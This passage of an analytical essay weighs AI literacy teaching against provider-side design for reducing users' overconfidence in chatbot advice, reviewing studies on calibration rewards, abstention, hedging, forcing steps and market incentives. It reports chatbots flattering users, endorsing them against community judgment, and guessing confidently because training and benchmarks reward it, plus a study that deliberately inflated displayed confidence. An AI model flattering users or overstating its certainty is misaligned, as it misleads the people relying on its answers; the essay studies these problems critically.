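Psychologists call a measure that builds people's competence a boost. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, contrast it with a nudge, which changes the setting in which people choose, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when the measure ends. If a provider removes a label that marks doubtful answers, users lose its help immediately. A user who has learned to look up every legal citation can keep doing so with any chatbot, including one whose provider has done nothing about overconfidence.

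Boosts work only if people are willing to learn and to make an effort each time. A change to the setting also reaches people who are tired or have never heard of the problem, but it helps only where someone has made it, possibly for their own benefit. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own decisions may prefer boosts even if they achieve less.

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had long worked on measures aimed at individuals, attacked that approach in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023). The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame" as a matter of the rules and incentives under which people act. Boosts and most nudges belong to the i-frame, as would a school course on AI or a warning under a chatbot's answers. A law that made providers liable for confidently stated errors would belong to the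 s-frame.

Chater and Loewenstein argue that measures aimed at individuals usually have small effects and draw attention away from reforms that would achieve more. They also accuse companies of promoting such measures for that reason. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of calculating a personal carbon footprint, and makers of packaging supported campaigns that blamed litter on careless individuals. Some AI companies fund AI literacy programmes, so these companies are open to the same suspicion.

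Experiments support part of the charge that courses displace regulation. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported six experiments in which people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a green-energy nudge. But the effect disappeared when people learned how little the nudge would achieve and thought of the tax as less costly. Telling people accurately how much a course helps might therefore stop it from displacing regulation.

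Defenders of individual measures reply that governments can combine them with systemic ones. Smokers face health warnings as well as taxes and bans, and the warnings may have helped make the taxes acceptable. Systemic reform can also take years or fail in parliament, and people need some protection in the meantime. A remedy can also work even if its sponsor has an interest in promoting it. Facebook had an obvious interest in promoting tips for readers, but Guess and colleagues found that the tips helped Americans. The National Endowment for Financial Education, which promotes financial education courses, helped pay for the review by Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer that found such courses hardly worked.

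These replies show that education and regulation can coexist, but not that they do in practice. Chater and Loewenstein's claim is about politics, so testing it would require studying whether legislators who fund AI literacy become less willing to regulate providers, which trials of courses cannot show.

### What carries over to AI advice

Practice with scored answers has the best record in these fields, and a course on AI could easily include it. Students could state their confidence in each of a set of AI answers, see which were right, and compare their confidence with the share that were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that one or two rounds would bring most of the improvement in calibration. To improve discrimination, the course would also have to teach the subject or methods for judging answers, as the forecasting module did.

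The practice should include each kind of failure students are likely to meet. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a source may be no more alert than before to an answer that omits an important exception. Similarly, the students in Bahner and colleagues' study learned to watch for missed alarms but kept trusting the diagnoses.

Financial education gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. If overconfidence varies across users with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would reduce it by two points on average, and an effect of 0.20 by four. That could be worthwhile for a cheap course taken by millions, but most of a 15-point error would remain.

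Feedback is harder to provide after the course ends, because chatbot users seldom learn whether an answer was right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and the students on the simulated spacecraft could see the system fail. Those who had only heard about failures caught up after a single missed alarm, presumably because they noticed it.

Another obstacle is that AI changes quickly. Compound interest works as it did 50 years ago, while a chatbot can behave differently after an update. If a student learns from practice that answers they feel 90% sure of are right only 70% of the time, they might lower their confidence to 70%. If a new model then makes those answers right 90% of the time, the student is underconfident by 20 points. A list of a model's typical mistakes would also go out of date. General methods should last longer. The forecasting module taught people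 to ask how often similar things had happened before, and it helped with political events that nobody had foreseen when they took it. An AI user could likewise ask how often the current model has been right about similar questions, but would need recent figures for that model.

Unlike a gauge or a headline, a chatbot can also respond to a user's doubts with a new, fluent defence of its mistake, and training in the older fields did not prepare people for that.

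Just-in-time teaching, such as a short reminder when someone asks a medical or legal question, would avoid some of these problems because the lesson has less time to fade and can cover the model in use. Schools cannot deliver the reminder at that moment, but the provider can, because it controls the screen where the reminder would appear.

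## What providers can change and how well it works

Besides displaying reminders, providers can train the model to answer differently or change how its answers are presented to users. Like an AI literacy course, either measure works only if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and their confidence moves closer to their accuracy.

### Training models to state their confidence

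A model can warn users about doubtful answers only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes them from sound ones. Steyvers and colleagues looked for such a signal in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A to D. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability of "true". The signal was useful but imperfect. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on short answers.

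One way to get a model to state such probabilities accurately is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, stated confidence makes no difference, and a model that always claims to be 99% sure scores as well as one that reports its doubts. The developer can correct this by subtracting a penalty for misstated confidence:

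1. The model answers a question and states a probability *q* that the answer is right.
2. A program compares the answer with the known solution and records *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program calculates the reward from *c* and *q*.
4. The developer adjusts the model towards attempts with higher rewards and repeats the process with many other questions.

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

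The penalty is the squared gap used in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the reward averages out to:

average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term disappears only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 95% scores 0.24 on average, while one that states 60% scores 0.36, the highest possible average for that answer. The first term rewards accuracy, which is necessary because with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

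The formula also rewards discrimination. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets all of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. It is right 70% of the time overall, so stating 70% confidence every time would make it perfectly calibrated. Its average score would then be 0.49. If it stated 100% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, its average score would be 0.58.

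*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to express their uncertainty faithfully. The version with a penalty needs questions with known answers. A model that has learned to judge its certainty on mathematics and trivia may judge it less reliably when asked whether a business plan is sound, which is hard to check.

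### Training models to decline

A developer can also train for abstention, in which the model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. Answering then pays only under this condition:

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as on many benchmarks, the model should always guess. If the penalty is 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 4 points, only when it is more than 80% sure. Choosing the penalty *k* requires judging how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on how the answer will be used.

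One measure of abstention is the guessing rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly. The rate leaves out questions the model got right, so it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall. A hypothetical model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest makes 6 errors per 100 questions, while one that answers only 40% correctly and guesses on 12% of the rest makes about 7. The rate also does not penalize excessive caution, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

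Whether abstention helps users depends on which answers the AI withholds. In the earlier example, an AI was right on 70 of 100 questions, and a user who accepted 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones got 69.4 right. Suppose the AI now declines to answer 20 of the 30 questions it would get wrong and 5 of the 70 it would get right, and the user's habits stay the same. The user then accepts 7 wrong answers instead of 21 and gets 72.3 questions right, about as many as after Lesson B, without having learned anything. Of the answers the user accepts, 89% are right, up from 75%, so high confidence in them is better justified. But if the AI withheld more than about 10 right answers instead of 5, the user's score would fall below 69.4.

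In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people got more answers right without AI than with it, so a model that declined to answer would probably have made them more accurate as well as less confident.

### Reducing flattery

Reducing sycophancy helps even users who have not been taught about it, because it makes their assumption that the AI is honest more accurate. In the earlier example, the user assumed the AI was honest when there was an even chance that it was flattering them, and they became overconfident by over 16 points after it agreed with them once. If the provider cuts the chance of flattery to 10%, the overconfidence falls to about 4 points.

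Partially reducing flattery may help informed users less. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, moderate flattery was more dangerous for these users than constant flattery. A provider that reduced flattery from 90% of replies to 50% could therefore make the remaining flattery harder for them to detect.

Providers would have to change how the model selects evidence as well as remove compliments, because the harm in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle seemed to come from the chatbot's choice of examples. Having the model turn users' statements into questions, as the UK AI Security Institute did, would also mean that users don't have to remember to phrase things neutrally.

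OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, so providers can act on the problem when it is obvious. But reducing flattery has a drawback, since participants in Naveed and Fain's study liked and trusted a chatbot less when it was less flattering.

### Putting doubt into words

A model that estimates its uncertainty well still has to communicate it. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models at the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which led people to rely on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording affected people's confidence in an answer, which was lowest with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure".

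Each participant in that experiment saw all three wordings equally often, whatever the model's internal probability, so nobody used an assistant whose wording always matched that probability. People who used a well-calibrated assistant for weeks might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

The experiment also shows why better judgment of an answer does not always lead to a better decision. On multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

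*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedges in AI answers. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Most also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

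| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised the accuracy of people's final answers by 9 points. General hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The AI was right on exactly half of the questions, so the averages allow a rough estimate of overreliance. By that estimate, people accepted about 67% of the AI's wrong answers without hedges and about 52% with first-person hedges, while their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. Their average confidence in their final answers stayed about the same as their accuracy rose, so they were probably less overconfident.

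The hedges seem to have prompted people to check answers. They were added at random, so they cannot have shown which answers were wrong. In the group with first-person hedges, participants searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Yet they were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. Without AI, 93% of answers came partly from an internet search, which is probably why people without AI did best. A hedge will help less if someone has no time to search or cannot judge the results.

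More detailed uncertainty signals can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information attached to the whole answer, to the relations it stated, and to individual tokens (words or word fragments). Token-level information made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Answer-level and relation-level information lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but relation-level information also made them less likely to open links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead.

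The simplest wording change is a fixed disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes, but it helps only if it leads people to check the AI's answers. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had read such a warning and were still easily misled. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not clearly reduce a flattering chatbot's influence.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts the user instead of informing them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people. For each pictured meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement to make the meal healthier. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others had to click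 to see the suggestion, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI had misidentified the ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the groups with a forcing step. With the forcing step, people found the right ingredient despite the bad advice 27% of the time, up from 8%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the forcing step did not clearly reduce overreliance.

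Across all the meals, people identified the ingredient about equally often with a forcing step (57%) and without one (56%), so any improvement when the AI was wrong must have come with worse performance when it was right. The averages imply that acceptance of right advice fell from about 72% to 67%. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, but they also became less inclined to accept advice in general. Because the AI was usually right, the gains and losses cancelled out.

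Participants found the versions with a forcing step more complex, and they tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. When the advice was bad, a forcing step raised their share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. The share for other people rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Forcing steps therefore share a weakness with voluntary courses, which also mainly help people who like thinking.

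Providers could reduce the annoyance by interrupting people only when they are likely to make a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors who had just reported high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

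The researchers then adjusted what the AI displayed. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, a reason its answer might be wrong. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23% and decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate. When trust was below 5, an explanation in favour of the AI's answer reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Always showing counter-explanations worked less well. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen no counter-explanations.

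Making people with high trust wait ten seconds also reduced overreliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra work.

These results are among the best for any change in presentation, because both kinds of error fell. But they come from groups of only 20 or 30 people per version, who always learned the right answer straight away. The system also relied on people reporting, after every problem, how much they trusted it. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their methods were not accurate enough.

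### Evidence, explanations and the AI's "values"

A fluent explanation can support a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations increased people's reliance on both. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistency is a clue to a particular error, so a provider that trains a model to write smoother explanations may remove clues that users need.

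Sources help only if people look at them or know their reputation. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier research people opened linked sources in only 10% to 28% of cases, so their own experiment put the evidence inside the interface. For each of eight factual claims, 208 people saw an AI's verdict, could open two documents beside it, and then either used the verdict or called for more research. Some people saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a percentage.

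Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the AI's verdict in 73.4% of cases when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 1.0. The type of explanation made no clear difference to their reliance or confidence, but 55% to 57% of people with a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one, so an explanation can partly replace checking.

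The experiment had no group without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents improved people's judgment. Participants could also reject a verdict without finding the right one, which made caution easy. Placing evidence beside an answer clearly gets more people to read the evidence, though they may judge it by superficial signs. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility.

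A provider could also give people information about the AI before they start. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, such as a description of a favourite food, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The chart was based on the model's answers to questions from an international survey. The AI's share of the final text was 36% among people who saw no chart and 24% among those who saw it first. Two other versions, in which people answered the survey themselves before seeing the AI's values, had no clear effect.

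The study measured the share of text that came from the AI, and suggestions about someone's favourite food are seldom right or wrong. The texts also became less alike, which is a different kind of benefit. Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so participants were probably reacting to the idea that an AI has values rather than to bias in what it wrote. If people reacted the same way to factual advice, they might simply take less of it.

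### Confidence figures that users cannot check

Many of these measures rely on the AI's signals being accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they are not. In their first experiment, 126 people identified American cities from photographs, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence figure, and could then change their own answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

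After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right. On the next 30 photographs, their overreliance rate was 41%, compared with 28% in the group given accurate confidence figures. The underconfident AI increased underreliance from 73% to 83%. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was accurate, but only by 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

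Exaggerating the AI's confidence by ten points was thus enough to lose more than a third of the benefit, and most people did not notice the exaggeration. A user who sees one answer at a time cannot tell whether answers marked "80%" are correct 80% of the time. Checking this requires many answers and their solutions, which the provider is much better placed to collect. The researchers conclude that the fundamental remedy is for developers to calibrate the figures.

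### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better decisions when advice looked more certain than it was. They first recorded how thousands of answers changed after advice, on tasks such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was the average judgment of earlier participants. People changed their responses only about half the time. The researchers then used a model of this behaviour to find which distortion of the advice's stated confidence would produce the most accurate final answers.

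displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*αA* + *β*))

*A* is the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, according to its original confidence. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the displayed confidence is the same as the original. Raising *β* to 1 makes advice at 50% appear as 73% and advice at 80% appear as 92%. The researchers fitted *α* and *β* to their data and tested the result on new participants. British participants who saw the exaggerated figures ended up 5.2 points more accurate than those who saw the original ones. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for photographs of cities.

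The conflict with Li and colleagues probably arises because the studies differ in how much better the advice was than the people. On the paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice 90%. If their errors were unrelated, the advice would be right and the person wrong in about 33 of every 100 cases, and the reverse in only 6. Anything that makes people follow such advice more often will help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%. By the same calculation, only the AI would be right in about 24 cases and only the person in about 20. Following the AI more often gains little there, and knowing when to follow it matters more.

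Exaggeration therefore corrects underreliance, the more common error in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, by giving people false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say that their methods are not suitable for practical use. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more convincing, so it would leave some people worse off without their consent. It would stop working once users found out, and they might then distrust accurate figures too. Providers could also use the need to correct underreliance to defend any confident tone that pleased customers. Telling users how often they and the AI have each been right would be a more honest way to correct underreliance, because it gives them a sound reason to follow better advice.

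### More accurate models and less checking

The most familiar improvement is to make the model more accurate. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that this creates a false sense of certainty and weakens people's habit of checking, which they call the "accuracy paradox". Their argument is conceptual, but Jones and colleagues' experiment supports part of it. Students who had seen an assistant answer correctly four times accepted nearly every false answer it then gave.

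A better model would leave people worse off only if they became much less vigilant. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy and users stop checking altogether. They now accept 5 wrong answers in 100. To accept fewer with the old model, they would have had to catch more than three quarters of its 20 errors. Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed wrong advice in 73% of cases, fell far short of that. Better accuracy therefore usually reduces the number of mistakes, but users may be more confident in those that remain, which is a reason to combine it with abstention and honest signals of doubt.

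### Teaching and design together

Money for reducing overconfidence could go to teaching, design or both, and comparing them requires varying both in the same experiment. Li and colleagues came close with a second experiment, in which another 126 people did the same task after some training. They read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and what that meant. They also saw the correct answer after each practice photograph, and how accurate they and the AI had been. The table shows how many points the AI's advice added to people's accuracy.

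| AI's average stated confidence (it was right 70% of the time) | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Correcting the overconfident AI's figures, without any training, added 4.7 points. Training people about the overconfident AI added 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, even though 74% of them now recognised the problem. Training added less because it reduced overreliance on the overconfident AI from 41% to 32% but raised underreliance from 73% to 80%, as Lesson A did in the invented example. Correcting the figures reduced overreliance to 28% and left underreliance at 73%. When people learned that the AI exaggerated its confidence, they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before.

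The comparison favours design, but it has limitations. The researchers ran the two experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign people to receive training. Each group had only 42 people, and the training was short. It told people that the AI was overconfident but gave them no practice in adjusting its figures, for example by reading "80%" as 70%.

Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists, pauses and other steps at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching clinicians about their biases did. Hospitals can make such steps part of their routine without any change to a product, so the finding is stronger evidence for intervening at the moment of decision than for provider-side measures in particular.

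Design may also add to what teaching achieves. In the trial by Qazi's group, traffic lights did this for physicians who had taken a course. Because every physician had taken it, the trial cannot show whether the lights would have helped untrained physicians as much.

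## Whether providers have reason to reduce overconfidence

Premise 3 of the argument for education is that providers lack sufficient reason to correct overconfidence from AI advice. A provider might gain from a chatbot that admits doubt, because a customer who loses money through a wrong answer may cancel. But the provider might lose if people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, or if a model that says "I don't know" does worse on the tests buyers use to compare models. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) warns that as AI tools spread through daily life, people become more exposed to the incentives of the companies that own the tools.

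### What users reward

Users' preferences influence a chatbot through its training. A developer collects people's judgments of which answers are better and trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who judge answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. A chatbot can then score higher by inventing a plausible answer than by admitting that it doesn't know.

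People also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read one reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Endorsement made people rate themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right", depending on the experiment, and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely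 to come back. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Their comparison exaggerates the demand for flattery because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved, so some of the preference may just be a dislike of criticism. They did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people describe a personal situation to three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of them, after a single session with three short exchanges per chatbot. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, the researchers assigned the chatbots. People with the agreeable one found their conversations more helpful throughout, and felt better understood as the weeks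 passed. They did not become more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot, so the agreeable chatbot's appeal did not depend on making them more certain.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Participants rated a chatbot told to be more sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03), and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The more sycophantic version increased people's certainty about their decisions more than the ordinary one did, so a chatbot that makes its users more certain is not always more popular.

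| Study | Versions compared | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or disapproving | Endorsing |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Agreeable, neutral or challenging | Agreeable, by a small majority |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or accuracy first | Ordinary |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or extra sycophantic | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

These results are compatible if most users like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have tuned their models to that level. Such a company would gain nothing by flattering users more and would lose some goodwill by flattering them less. It could still serve the large minority who chose a neutral or challenging chatbot, perhaps with a separate product.

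There is less evidence on whether expressions of doubt put users off than there is on flattery. In the experiment on hedged medical answers by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people were less keen to use the system when it hedged in the first person, but not when it hedged in general terms. Providers may therefore be able to express doubt impersonally without losing popularity, though the first-person wording did more to improve participants' accuracy.

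*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The study examined conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. Claude could distort a user's judgment by confirming a story of persecution, for example, or a user's actions by writing a complete script for a message to a partner. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

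The exceptions were conversations that showed signs of harm after users had acted on Claude's scripts or value judgments. Approval of these was well below average, often because users regretted what they had done. When users had apparently adopted a false belief, however, approval was above average. People can penalize a mistake they have discovered, but a false belief feels the same as a true one, so someone made overconfident by a chatbot's advice is likely to be satisfied until the error comes to light.

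Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply, and users who give a thumbs up or down may be unusual. They also tested whether training would amplify users' apparent preference for deference. On 360 prompts written to provoke harmful deference, they used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The selected replies supported deference about as often as randomly chosen ones, so selecting with the preference model neither noticeably amplified deference nor reduced it.

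### What benchmarks reward

Even if every user preferred models that admitted doubt, providers would have another reason to train them to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors are statistically unavoidable in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" about those birthdays, but often does not. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame the way the field scores models.

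On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses none, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. By the earlier condition for abstention, a model should then answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 10 right.

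| Threshold | Penalty per error | Model that declines | Model that always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With the usual scoring, the guessing model ranks first even though it gives 30 wrong answers and the other model gives none.

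Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale but could still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing errors. They argue that adding another test for invented facts would change little, because guessing would still raise a model's score on nearly all the others. They want the existing benchmarks to adopt confidence thresholds.

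A provider that trains its model to abstain instead of guessing falls behind on the leaderboards if its competitors don't do the same. A change in the scoring would affect all providers at once. The current scoring is an obstacle to honest models, but it is a weak argument for education, since a few benchmark designers could change it more easily than schools could teach a billion users to allow for guessing. A provider can also reward abstention in its own training and accept a lower public score. How reluctant it is to do so depends on how much its customers care about the leaderboards.

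Models still seldom hedge when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the models' hedging had a discrimination score of only 0.56, little better than the 0.5 for guessing.

### Whether competition rewards honesty

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), explain why a more honest company can fail to win customers by exposing its rivals' faults, even when advertising is free. In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, and guests who do not think ahead also spend $20 on extras, such as parking and telephone calls, that cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent could reveal the charges for extras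 and offer rooms at $100 with extras included. But a guest who learns about the charges can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience worth $10. The first hotel then costs that guest $90 in all, less than Transparent's $100, so nobody switches.

The economists call this the curse of debiasing. A hotel that educates a competitor's customers makes them less profitable for that competitor but doesn't win their business.

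Hiding the price of the extras pays only if enough customers are naive. A hotel that charges $20 for extras sells them only to naive guests, while one that charges $10 sells them to everyone. Hiding is therefore an equilibrium when:

share of naive customers > cost of avoiding the extras ÷ price of the extras

In the hotel example, the threshold is $10 ÷ $20, or 50%. If 60% of guests are naive, a hotel earns an average of $12 per guest by charging $20, compared with $10 by charging $10. The model then gives these prices under perfect competition.

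| Naive guests | Room | Extras | Total for a naive guest | Total for an informed guest, with inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20 | $100 | – |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 |
| Under 50% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

Informing 40% of guests raises the bill for the rest by $8, because fewer naive guests are left to subsidise the rooms. Informing more than half can lower the hidden price for everyone, including guests who were never informed. If AI services worked like these hotels, a small literacy programme could leave untaught users worse off, while a very large one could change what providers offer.

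Some parts of the model fit AI services well. Many people choose a chatbot without considering how often it will be wrong about their own questions, and the provider knows more about this than they do. Gabaix and Laibson also argue that naivety can persist even though customers learn, because new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new ways to hide things. A chatbot's faults likewise change with each new version.

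The hotel comparison fits less well when it comes to the source of profit. The hotel earns $20 from a naive guest, but a provider earns nothing directly from a wrong answer about tax. It gains indirectly, through heavier use or lower spending on checking, and heavier use of a flat-rate subscription can lose it money. So it is unclear whether naive users subsidise informed ones in the way that naive hotel guests do.

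Whether a provider gains from reducing overconfidence also depends on how it does so. If it teaches customers that all chatbots make mistakes and should be checked, they can apply the lesson to any rival's chatbot, much as the guests educated by the hotel Transparent stayed at its rival. But customers can skip much of the checking if the provider marks which of its own answers are doubtful, and they lose that benefit if they switch. The curse of debiasing therefore gives providers little reason to pay for general lessons, but they can still compete on how accurately they mark doubtful answers.

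The value of those signals depends on how good the model already is. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The model is reliable near the pylons and unreliable in the middle of long gaps, and users cannot see where the pylons are. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance is on long spans, so the average a person experiences while crossing is 6.8. Someone who can tolerate an average of at most 6 will not use the bridge without knowing where the pylons are. If the provider shows where they are, that person can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

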